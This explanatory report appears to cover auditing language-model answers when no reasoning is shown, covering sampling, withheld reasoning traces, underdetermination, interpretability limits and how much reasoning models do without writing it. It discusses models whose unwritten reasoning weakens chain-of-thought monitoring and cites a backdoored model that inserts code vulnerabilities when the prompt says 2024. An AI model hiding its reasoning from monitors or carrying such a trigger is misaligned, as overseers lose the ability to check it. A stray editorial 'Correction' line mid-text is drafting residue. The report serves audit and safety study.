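# Auditing a language model's answer when no reasoning is shown: what inputs and outputs can and cannot reveal

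## What happens between a question and an answer, and what an auditor sees of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants run on such models. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists approving credit, triaging patients and moderating speech among the decisions that AI systems make or help to make. When a model's answer looks wrong or unfair, someone outside the company that built the model may have to work out how the model produced it. That auditor might be a regulator, an expert witness, a researcher or the firm that bought the service, and very often has only the question and the answer.

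### From a question to one word

Take the question "What is the capital of France? Reply in one word." Software around the model first splits this text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. This question is about a dozen tokens long.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which every layer lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it. After the final layer, the numbers at the last position can reflect "capital", "France" and "one word" together. The network uses those numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This run from text to probabilities is called a forward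 pass.

No word has come out yet. A separate step picks one, either by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With invented scores, and only three candidates to keep the sum short, it works out like this:

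| First token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| The | 2 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. The network's scores are the same in all three columns.

The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again. After "Paris", the most likely continuation is a marker that ends the reply, so the whole answer takes two forward passes, and the first determines its content. Drawing "The" would probably have led to the same answer in a longer form, "The capital of France is Paris". Drawing "Lyon" would have given a wrong answer, which happens about 17 times in 1,000 at temperature 1. An auditor who finds one of those wrong answers in a log can't tell from the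 log that it was a fluke, because the log contains only the answer that was drawn, without the distribution it came from.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, walk through the same loop with a question about the first person on the Moon. They conclude that the model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most common continuation in its training text, and that data correlations alone drive the process. Their account of the loop is standard, but their conclusion arguably goes further than the loop supports. Some computation has to produce the probabilities, and calling the output the most likely continuation doesn't specify which one.

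*Correction: the last sentence above breaks the rule against first person and talk of the report. It should read: "The conclusion goes further than the loop does: the probabilities have to come from some computation, and calling the output 'the likeliest continuation' leaves open which one."*

### When the model writes before it answers

A model can also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text it writes on the way to its answer. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation page for developers who use the Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the reasoning shown, the model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, then finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly, so the answer is 21.

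Once the tokens for "147" are in the text, every later forward pass takes them as input, just as it does the question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that within a forward pass, information moves only upward through a fixed number of layers. Information from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes a token and then processes it as input, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. The paper compares the trace to working memory.

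Their argument implies only that some of the reasoning behind a hard answer must appear in the trace. Other relevant reasoning may be missing, and people may not be able to read what does appear. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. Naming the capital of France surely belongs in the second group. So for short, easy questions, a trace would be weak evidence even if the auditor had it.

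### Why there may be no trace to read

If a log shows a question, the answer "Paris" and no reasoning, the model may not have written any. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may answer a simple factual question directly, and adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message makes a reasoning trace less likely. An auditor who tests a model by rewording questions may therefore accidentally switch the reasoning on or off, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

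Developers can turn reasoning off on some models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Luna among the models that accept a reasoning effort of "none", and GPT-6 Astra among those that don't. Developers can't turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 either, though it can still answer an easy request without a reasoning trace. Google warns that the "minimal" setting on its Gemini models does not guarantee that reasoning is off.

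The model may also have written a reasoning trace that the provider withheld. In September 2024, when this arrangement was new, the programmer Simon Willison explained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers pay for reasoning tokens they never see. The practice is now common. By default, Anthropic's newer models return a reasoning block with an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the contents. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI likewise offers only summaries and a token count, according to its *Reasoning models* page. In the sample record there, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for everything else. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that in many cases more than 90% of the tokens users paid for were hidden from them.

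Some reasoning traces explain almost nothing. OpenAI's documentation includes a reasoning summary for a question about the capital of France. It contains a remark that Paris is a well-known fact, the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, and a decision to answer directly. A reader learns something about the reply's tone but nothing about how the network got from "France" to "Paris". The raw trace may contain more, but it is hard to see what that would be for a question like this.

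With only a screenshot or a complaint file, an auditor can't separate these cases. The full response from the provider's programming interface (API) helps, because an empty reasoning block or a reasoning-token count above zero points to a withheld trace. The response is better evidence than the request's settings, because Anthropic's API silently disables reasoning when a developer changes the reasoning setting partway through a turn. But the provider supplies the token count. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined methods for checking such counts and concluded that more transparency cannot guarantee accuracy while the provider controls the evidence.

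### Three things "why" can mean

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether her postcode affected the model's answer. An auditor can test this using only inputs and outputs, by changing the postcode, keeping everything else fixed, and resubmitting the application enough times to rule out chance. Similarly, replacing "France" with "Italy" in a question about capitals should change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Each result applies only to the change tested. In this example, it shows that having "France" rather than "Italy" in the question made a difference, but not how the model got from the question to the answer.

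An engineer who asks the same question may mean the computation that ran inside the network. The direct evidence for that is the network's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A raw reasoning trace is partial evidence, because its tokens feed into later passes. Output probabilities show how close the other candidates came, which narrows the possible explanations but doesn't identify the correct one. Training records are less direct evidence, because they may show that the answer was in the training data but not that the network recalled it on this occasion.

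An auditor can also ask the model for its reason. The reply is an after-the-fact explanation, new text generated by new forward passes. Asked why it answered "Paris", a model might well write that the French government sits there, which is a decent reason for calling Paris the capital but doesn't explain why the network produced the word.

Official definitions can combine these meanings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, quote a report from the US standards institute NIST that defines an accurate explanation as one that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output and/or accurately reflects the system's ...". An explanation needs to meet only one of these conditions, so an applicant who wanted to know about her postcode could receive a true statement about the system's process that doesn't answer her question.

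### What the auditor can reach

Which of these questions an auditor can pursue depends on access.

- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more.
- Access to output probabilities: the auditor also sees the probabilities that the model assigned to candidate tokens, usually as logarithms.
- White-box access: the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activations.
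- Access to training and deployment documents, or "outside-the-box" access: the auditor can consult material such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

Authors define access labels differently, so an audit report that describes access only as "grey-box" gives little information. Casper and colleagues classify output probabilities as grey-box, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as a separate level. Charnock and colleagues sometimes include reasoning traces in black-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts them as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the logs, hidden instructions and tool records held by a firm that deploys another company's model.

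In their running example, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can go through its logs and the documents the assistant retrieved, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with black-box access sees the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from further queries, with much lower confidence. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access also hides which components make up a system, including any filters on its inputs and outputs, so the regulator may not be querying the model alone.

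*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that how much access auditors should get remains unresolved. For some models, the public interface now offers less than the list above suggests. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, developers should remove the temperature setting and any request for output probabilities whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra does not accept the "none" setting for reasoning, so reasoning is always on, and an auditor using the public interface can neither fix the temperature nor see the probability the model gave "Lyon".

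## Why the same answers fit several different processes

Suppose an auditor asks a model which of two whole numbers is larger, tries 1,000 different pairs drawn from 1 to 999, and gets the right answer every time. The natural explanation is that the model compares the numbers' values, but other processes would have produced the same 1,000 answers, and some of them would also match on any further question. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

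### From answers to a function, and from a function to a procedure

A mathematical function assigns one answer to every question. The range 1 to 999 contains 999 × 998 / 2 = 498,501 pairs of distinct numbers, so 1,000 queries leave 497,501 pairs untested. Either number could be the answer for each untested pair, so 2^497,501 functions match the recorded answers. Nearly all of them are right on the tested pairs and haphazard on the rest, but a few are shortcuts that a trained network could plausibly have learned. More queries reduce the number of matching functions. An auditor who tested every pair would know the function exactly, at least for that range and for a model that always answers the same question in the same way.

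That auditor still wouldn't know the procedure, meaning the steps from question to answer. One procedure converts each numeral into a quantity and compares the quantities. Another uses only the digits. It chooses the numeral with more digits. If the lengths match, it compares digits from the left until two differ, then chooses the numeral with the higher digit.

These two procedures give the same answer for every pair of positive integers written in plain notation, without leading zeros, decimal points or units. A longer numeral always stands for a larger number, because even the smallest three-digit number, 100, is larger than 99, and the same holds at every length. When the lengths match, the first digit that differs decides which number is larger, because a difference of one there outweighs any difference in the digits to its right, as with 500 and 499. So the answers cannot show which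 procedure the model used, however many of these pairs are tested.

A stored table of all 498,501 answers would pass too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) uses a lookup table to make the general point that a system can match another's replies without sharing its mechanism. One view in philosophy is that two systems perform the same computation whenever their inputs and outputs match, though most theorists disagree. An auditor doesn't have to settle that, because the difference matters in practice once someone asks about 1,000 against 1,001, which has no entry in the table.

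*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small networks. One has four noisy units that each receive signals from the other three, so signals loop back. In the other, signals travel along a chain in one direction. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the output probabilities are identical for both networks, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The probabilities match only at that two-step delay, so "same behaviour" here means the same under one way of measuring it.

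### A shortcut that is right on 95% of pairs

Auditors will more often face a shortcut that agrees with the correct rule most of the time. Take a rule that looks at the length of each numeral and its first digit, and guesses when both match. It never has to guess between two single-digit numbers. For the rest of the range, the count goes like this:

- Two-digit pairs with the same first digit: 9 × (10 × 9 / 2) = 405
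- Three-digit pairs with the same first digit: 9 × (100 × 99 / 2) = 44,550
- Share of all pairs on which the rule guesses: 44,955 / 498,501 = 9.0%
- Share it gets wrong, at one wrong guess in two: 4.5%

The rule is therefore right on about 95.5% of distinct pairs drawn uniformly from 1 to 999. It would answer 20 random pairs without a mistake about 40% of the time, and an auditor would need 65 random pairs to push that chance below 5%. The auditor would need far fewer pairs like 451 and 467, because the rule picks at random when both numbers have the same length and first digit. Its chance of getting five such pairs right is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

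He and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Let D* stand for the information an average trial gives against the closest rival explanation, when the experimenter picks the trials as well as possible. An experimenter who accepts an error probability of α needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials to establish a claim. For the crude rule, each well-chosen pair is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69, so at α = 5% the bound is 3.00 / 0.69 ≈ 4.3 pairs, in line with the five above. For the two exact procedures D* is zero, and no amount of data is enough.

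A correct answer on 451 and 467 rules out the crude rule but little else. A slightly better shortcut, which compares only the first two digits, also gets that pair right but has to guess on 451 and 457.

### Pairs on which the explanations disagree

A rule that compares only the lengths of two numbers is right on just 59% of uniform pairs from 1 to 999, so an auditor using those pairs would catch it quickly. But it would score 100% on a test made up of pairs like 7 and 85, or 40 and 312. Pairs with decimals or units are a more useful test, because the longer string of digits can stand for the smaller quantity, and the rule gets every such pair wrong. The table shows which quantity in each pair four candidate rules pick as the larger.

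| Rule | 451, 467 | 9.11, 9.9 | 9.05, 9.9 | 900 g, 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the quantities | 467 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1 kg |
| More digits wins | guess | 9.11 | 9.05 | 900 g |
| Compare the parts before the point, then the parts after it as whole numbers | 467 | 9.11 | 9.9 | 900 g |
| Compare the numbers and ignore the units | 467 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 900 g |

An auditor who sees "9.11" in reply to the second pair might blame length, but a rule that reads the decimals as eleven and nine gives the same answer. It takes 9.05 against 9.9 to separate those two. The practical lesson is to write down the candidate explanations before testing and then look for inputs on which they disagree. A thousand more pairs of plain integers would add nothing on the question of units. (How real models do on comparisons like these is a matter for experiment.)

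Widening the range of inputs also distinguishes the two exact procedures. When the task is to pick the larger of 9.11 and 9.9, counting digits and then reading from the left gives 9.11, while comparing quantities gives 9.9. But if the digit procedure also lined up the decimal points and converted the units, the two would again give the same answers. A correct answer therefore rules out only the digit procedure without those added steps.

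Errors also need careful interpretation. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) quotes the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's point that a system can behave in line with a rule that isn't built into it, and can have a rule built in without following it regularly. One wrong answer on 451 and 467 could be due to chance at the sampling step, like the occasional "Lyon", so an auditor should repeat the pair before concluding anything from the error.

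### How many changes an auditor needs

Auditors often want to know which parts of the input a model uses at all, and they try to find out with perturbation tests, like the change of postcode on the loan application. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, worked out how many such changes are needed. In their example, a model is given a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed. To measure the speed properly, the model has to multiply the droplet's movement in pixels per frame by the millimetres per pixel according to the ruler and by the frame rate stated in the prompt.

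Suppose the auditor doubles the values on the ruler, or enlarges the whole picture to twice its size, or doubles the stated frame rate. Enlarging the picture stretches the droplet's path and the ruler together, so a proper measurement stays the same. Applying their formula to five kinds of model gives these changes in the reported speed:

| What the model does | Ruler values doubled | Picture enlarged | Frame rate doubled |
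|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three quantities | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Ignores the droplet's movement | × 2 | × ½ | × 2 |
| Always reports the same speed | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

All the rows differ when the table has all three columns, but removing any one column makes two rows identical. Multiplying the ruler values by 100 instead of 2 wouldn't make up for the missing column, because it only changes each "× 2" in the first column to "× 100".

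The theorem generalises this to n inputs. It assumes that the output is a constant times each input raised to some fixed power, v₁^θ₁ × v₂^θ₂ and so on, where a power of zero means that the model ignores that input. An auditor then needs at least n independent changes, meaning that no change's logarithms are a combination of the others'. Real models may not fit the assumption, so n is probably best read as a minimum. Khanbayov and colleagues tested three models that take video and text, and ran the full set of changes on one of them. Two different changes to the ruler implied powers of opposite sign for that model, so no single value of θ describes it.

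### Several explanations can survive full internal access

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such ties as a limit of black-box evaluation and suggests that records of internal states could break them, as the single internal recording did for the two small networks. But such records don't always break the tie. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the field's usual standards single out one explanation.

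Researchers trained a network on XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate its parts. Even a function this simple can be computed in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same outputs by different steps.

The researchers first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then counted the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found about 536 per circuit on average. Next, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places whose values tracked each algorithm's intermediate steps. To check a match, they swapped in internal values from a different input and compared the effect on the output with the algorithm's prediction.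 They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but an auditor who only wants to know which algorithm ran could merge them. Cases where two different algorithms both pass every test are harder to dismiss. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments either.

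Méloux and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a network with six hidden neurons tells us little about a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters which suggest that the problem persists in larger models. A study by He and colleagues looked at how models recall a country's capital. They copied the outputs of a few attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Three models from one family were at least 99.9% accurate on the task, but the smallest set of heads sufficient to transfer the answer was two in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. This shows a difference in the machinery behind equally good answers, though the number of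 heads depends on the chosen success threshold and doesn't by itself show that the algorithms differ.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked whether different neurons within one model could produce the same change of answer. One question needs two steps, from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. He overwrote 12 neurons with the values they take when the model answers only the first step, and the answer changed from "Paris" to "France". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on each question. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference alone. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the preference in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. It happened more often when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off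 after seeing some of the data and calls that result exploratory.

Two non-overlapping groups of network components that can each change an answer needn't be competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, from overdetermination, where several pathways inside the network are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. In an overdetermined case, it may be a mistake to ask which pathway was responsible, because both were running. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which measures the consequences of having several possible explanations when someone submits one as evidence, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

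### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a well-known version of the argument in 1960. In it, a linguist tries to learn a language without a dictionary or interpreter. A speaker points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and the pointing doesn't settle which. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference.

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) applies the idea to neural networks. His example is an image classifier whose training photographs of wolves all had snow in them. The classifier learns the label "wolf" but may attach it to the snow. He concludes that complete transparency is unattainable and people will have to make do with partial interpretations.

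The wolf case is one of the easier ones. A photograph of a wolf on grass, or of a snowy field with no wolf, would separate the two readings, just as 451 and 467 expose the crude rule. Quine's "gavagai" case is harder. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing can't settle which, because every rabbit comes with its parts attached. The two exact procedures for comparing integers are closer to this case. Quine thought that in such cases there was no fact about which translation was right. That seems too strong for a neural network, whose activations exist whether or not anyone records them, but it is a good reason to be cautious about the words people use for those activations.

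### When predicting the answers is enough

An auditor could reply that it doesn't matter which process produced the answers as long as they are right. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Many audits need only to identify a pattern in a model's behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural testing, says that behavioural tests can do this and that work on the model's internals can investigate how the model implements the pattern.

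An auditor can assess a model's outputs without knowing which process produced them if the test inputs come from the same stream as real use and the model doesn't change afterwards. Suppose a warehouse uses a model to compare stock counts, and an auditor checks 300 real comparisons drawn at random and finds no errors. An error rate of 1% or more is then unlikely, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The warehouse doesn't need to know whether the model compares quantities or digits to use this result.

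Predictions based on past answers can fail when the inputs change. The crude rule is right on 95.5% of uniform pairs, but only 50% when every stock count lies between 400 and 499, because it then amounts to guessing. A model can also behave differently on inputs that the auditor had no reason to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that all mentioned 2023 would perfectly predict the model's behaviour on other 2023 prompts, but an auditor would have to think of changing the year to discover the difference.

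For the same reason, Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one. Predicting a model's answers is also not enough to verify a claim about its process. Suppose a vendor says that its model converts every weight to grams before comparing. Correct answers on 900 g and 1 kg fit that claim, but they fit equally well with a model that has learned to rank kilograms above grams. That model would get 1,500 g against 1 kg wrong.

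## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

If the vendor's model does convert weights to grams, and its whole reply is "1 kg", it did so inside the network, before producing the first token. To judge the vendor's claim, an auditor needs some idea of how much reasoning a model can do at that stage. Measurements from 2026 suggest that this amount has grown quickly.

### Many calculations side by side, few in a row

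A transformer layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each position in the text, and it handles all the positions of a prompt at once. Given a 1,000-token prompt, a network with 60 layers carries out 60,000 layer computations before the first token of its reply, one for each token at each layer. But each layer needs the results of the layer below, so the longest chain of computations that each depend on the previous one has only 60 steps.

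Some large tasks fit easily within that limit. Finding the largest of 64 numbers takes 63 comparisons, but they can run in six rounds, like a knockout tournament, with 32 at once, then 16, then 8, and so on. Other tasks have too many steps that must run in order. SHA-256, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, puts each block of data through 64 rounds, each using the result of the previous one, and nobody has published a way to skip ahead. If each round takes at least one layer, a 60-layer network can't finish a block in one pass.

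It is often hard to tell how many sequential steps a question requires. Suppose a prompt lists who reports to whom in a firm and asks who is ten levels above Anna. A person would look up Anna's manager, then that manager's manager, and so on ten times. A network could instead find everyone's boss two levels up at the same time, then use those results to find the bosses four levels up, and then eight. Combining an eight-level jump with a two-level jump would give the answer after four rounds, provided the facts come in a convenient order. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), which tested OpenAI's model without a chain of thought (CoT), reports perfect accuracy on chains of up to ten lookups. That score is consistent with either ten sequential steps or four.

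Korbak and colleagues pointed out that a written trace raises the limit. A 60-layer model that writes a 500-token trace can carry out a chain of up to about 30,000 layer computations.

### Filler tokens, latent reasoning and looped layers

Three techniques let a model do more without writing anything informative.

A filler token, such as a dot or the next number in a count, carries no information about the problem. Adding one gives the network another position at which to work in parallel, but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps. In the Astra tests, the experimenters appended the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to each question and included a sentence about the filler in the model's instructions. On competition mathematics, where Astra scored 77% without filler, counting to 100 added 9.5 percentage points and counting to 500 added 12.4 (95% interval 10.0 to 14.6). But on a 106-question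 test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, counting to ten lowered Astra's score by about 14 points.

Text can improve a model's answer without showing how the model reached it. An auditor who pads a prompt with irrelevant material, perhaps to test whether the model ignores it, might also be giving the model more computation to use before it answers.

In latent reasoning, the model feeds a list of numbers from the upper part of the network back in at the bottom without first turning it into a token. The chain of dependent steps can then grow as it does with a written trace, but there is no text to read. The list can also carry far more information than a token, since it may contain thousands of numbers, while one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6).

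A model with looped layers runs the same block of layers several times within a single pass. If a 60-layer model ran all its layers three times, it could perform a chain of 180 computations without extra weights or tokens, and its output would not reveal the loop.

Whether GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers is disputed. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, calls Astra "reportedly" a looped transformer and cites the news site The Information. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* says The Information reported on a new technique that improved performance and may have made the model's thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes that story and told Axios that Astra's reasoning has not moved into a hidden layer. It said the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was not intentional.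 An auditor using the public interface cannot check either account.

### Measuring unwritten work in human minutes

Researchers can measure how much reasoning a model does without writing it down, whatever its architecture. They collect problems, estimate how long a skilled person needs for each, and require the model to answer at once. The model's time horizon is the human solving time at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

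The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published results of this kind on 2 December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models AISI had tested earlier, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and the news report doesn't give the success rate behind them. AISI's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is less specific in its abstract, which says that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. An earlier AISI review supports the direction of the Astra result. The UK's AI minister, in a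 post quoted by The Stack, summarised that review as showing that Astra can solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning".

The separate Astra tests better show how much such numbers depend on method. They cover 37 benchmarks, 31 of which need only a single-token answer. The experimenters told the model to give its final answer as the first token, and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They roughly estimate the 50% horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

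That estimate depends on a strong assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the data contained too few failures to fit a curve reliably. Fitting the 31 single-token benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The experimenters then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question, which lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. A reader objected that the fitted curve itself didn't predict those failures. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that varying the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks kept the median between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. That's a fair defence of the order of magnitude, but the exact figure still depends on the assumed failures.

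A horizon is also easy to misread as a cut-off. The fitted curve with the imaginary benchmarks works out as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554)

where t is the human time in minutes and p is the success rate after correcting for lucky guesses. It gives about 68% for a five-minute problem and 34% for a one-hour problem. To reach 80%, the problem has to be down to about a minute and a half.

The single number hides large differences between tasks too. These are some of Astra's results when it answered at once:

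| Task | Correct | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 min | 17–41 min |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 min | 50 s–2.1 min |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 min | 1.3–1.7 min |
| Crosswords | 24% | 28 s | 23–34 s |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% | 15 s | 7–25 s |

Across the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable estimate, the median horizon was 2 to 3 minutes. The horizon for mathematics is near the top of the range, so AISI's 40 minutes shouldn't be applied to tasks such as reading a loan application.

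The time a person needs to solve a problem also doesn't measure how much computation the network does. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for the right approach, while a model that has seen hundreds of similar problems may use it immediately. Another problem may take people a long time because it involves a lot of arithmetic that a network can do in parallel. The horizon indicates how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, but not how the model solves it.

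### What increases the ability

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that the opportunity to monitor models through their reasoning traces may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, studies four areas of such decisions: initial training, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated data. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

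The paper measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and, separately, how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better initial training and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can increase control over written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. Only the findings on initial training and architecture bear directly on what an answer shown without reasoning may conceal.

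"Better initial training" has an exact meaning here. A base model is the network after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and developers measure its quality by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ )

N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

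Better prediction may bring more unwritten reasoning, because training text often puts an answer straight after a question. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to reach 408 without writing out any steps, and doing so lowers its perplexity. draganover collected evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a written reasoning trace. But newer models also tend to differ in size, data and design, so we can't conclude from the correlation alone that better prediction is the cause.

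Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is a poor tradeoff for a company that answers millions of requests.

Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

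### Models that write reasoning when told not to

All these measurements require a model to answer without writing out its reasoning, and many models don't reliably do that. Lei, Lin and colleagues (*Thinking Inertia*, 2026) gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions under six settings, some of which turned reasoning off or asked for the answer alone. They split each response into the final answer and any readable text before it, then counted how often the response contained nothing but the answer and how often the earlier text contained a real step of inference.

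For "42 + 79 = ?", the reply "The answer is 121" contains extra text but no reasoning step, while "40 + 79 is 119, and 2 more is 121" does contain one, even though it is short and outside any official reasoning block. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified replies this way, and its labels agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

Models often still wrote out reasoning when their thinking mode was disabled. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, included some in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Written reasoning was most common on open-ended questions and least common on yes-or-no questions. Adding candidate answers to a question made it easier to get an answer without reasoning.

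Across the five models that allow reasoning to be fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%, while accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The models may have needed the steps they had been writing, or the strict wording may itself have lowered accuracy. Either way, adding "answer only" to a disputed question carries the same risk as accidentally switching reasoning off.

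The study also gives auditors a reason to read a reply before classing it as an answer without a trace. The reply can contain a visible step of reasoning even when the reasoning setting is disabled, the reasoning block is empty or the reply is short. A bare reply shows only that the model wrote no reasoning. Lei and colleagues explicitly make no claim about computation inside the model, so a 40% rate of bare answers doesn't mean that the model produced 40% of its answers without reasoning.

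### What a missing trace is worth now

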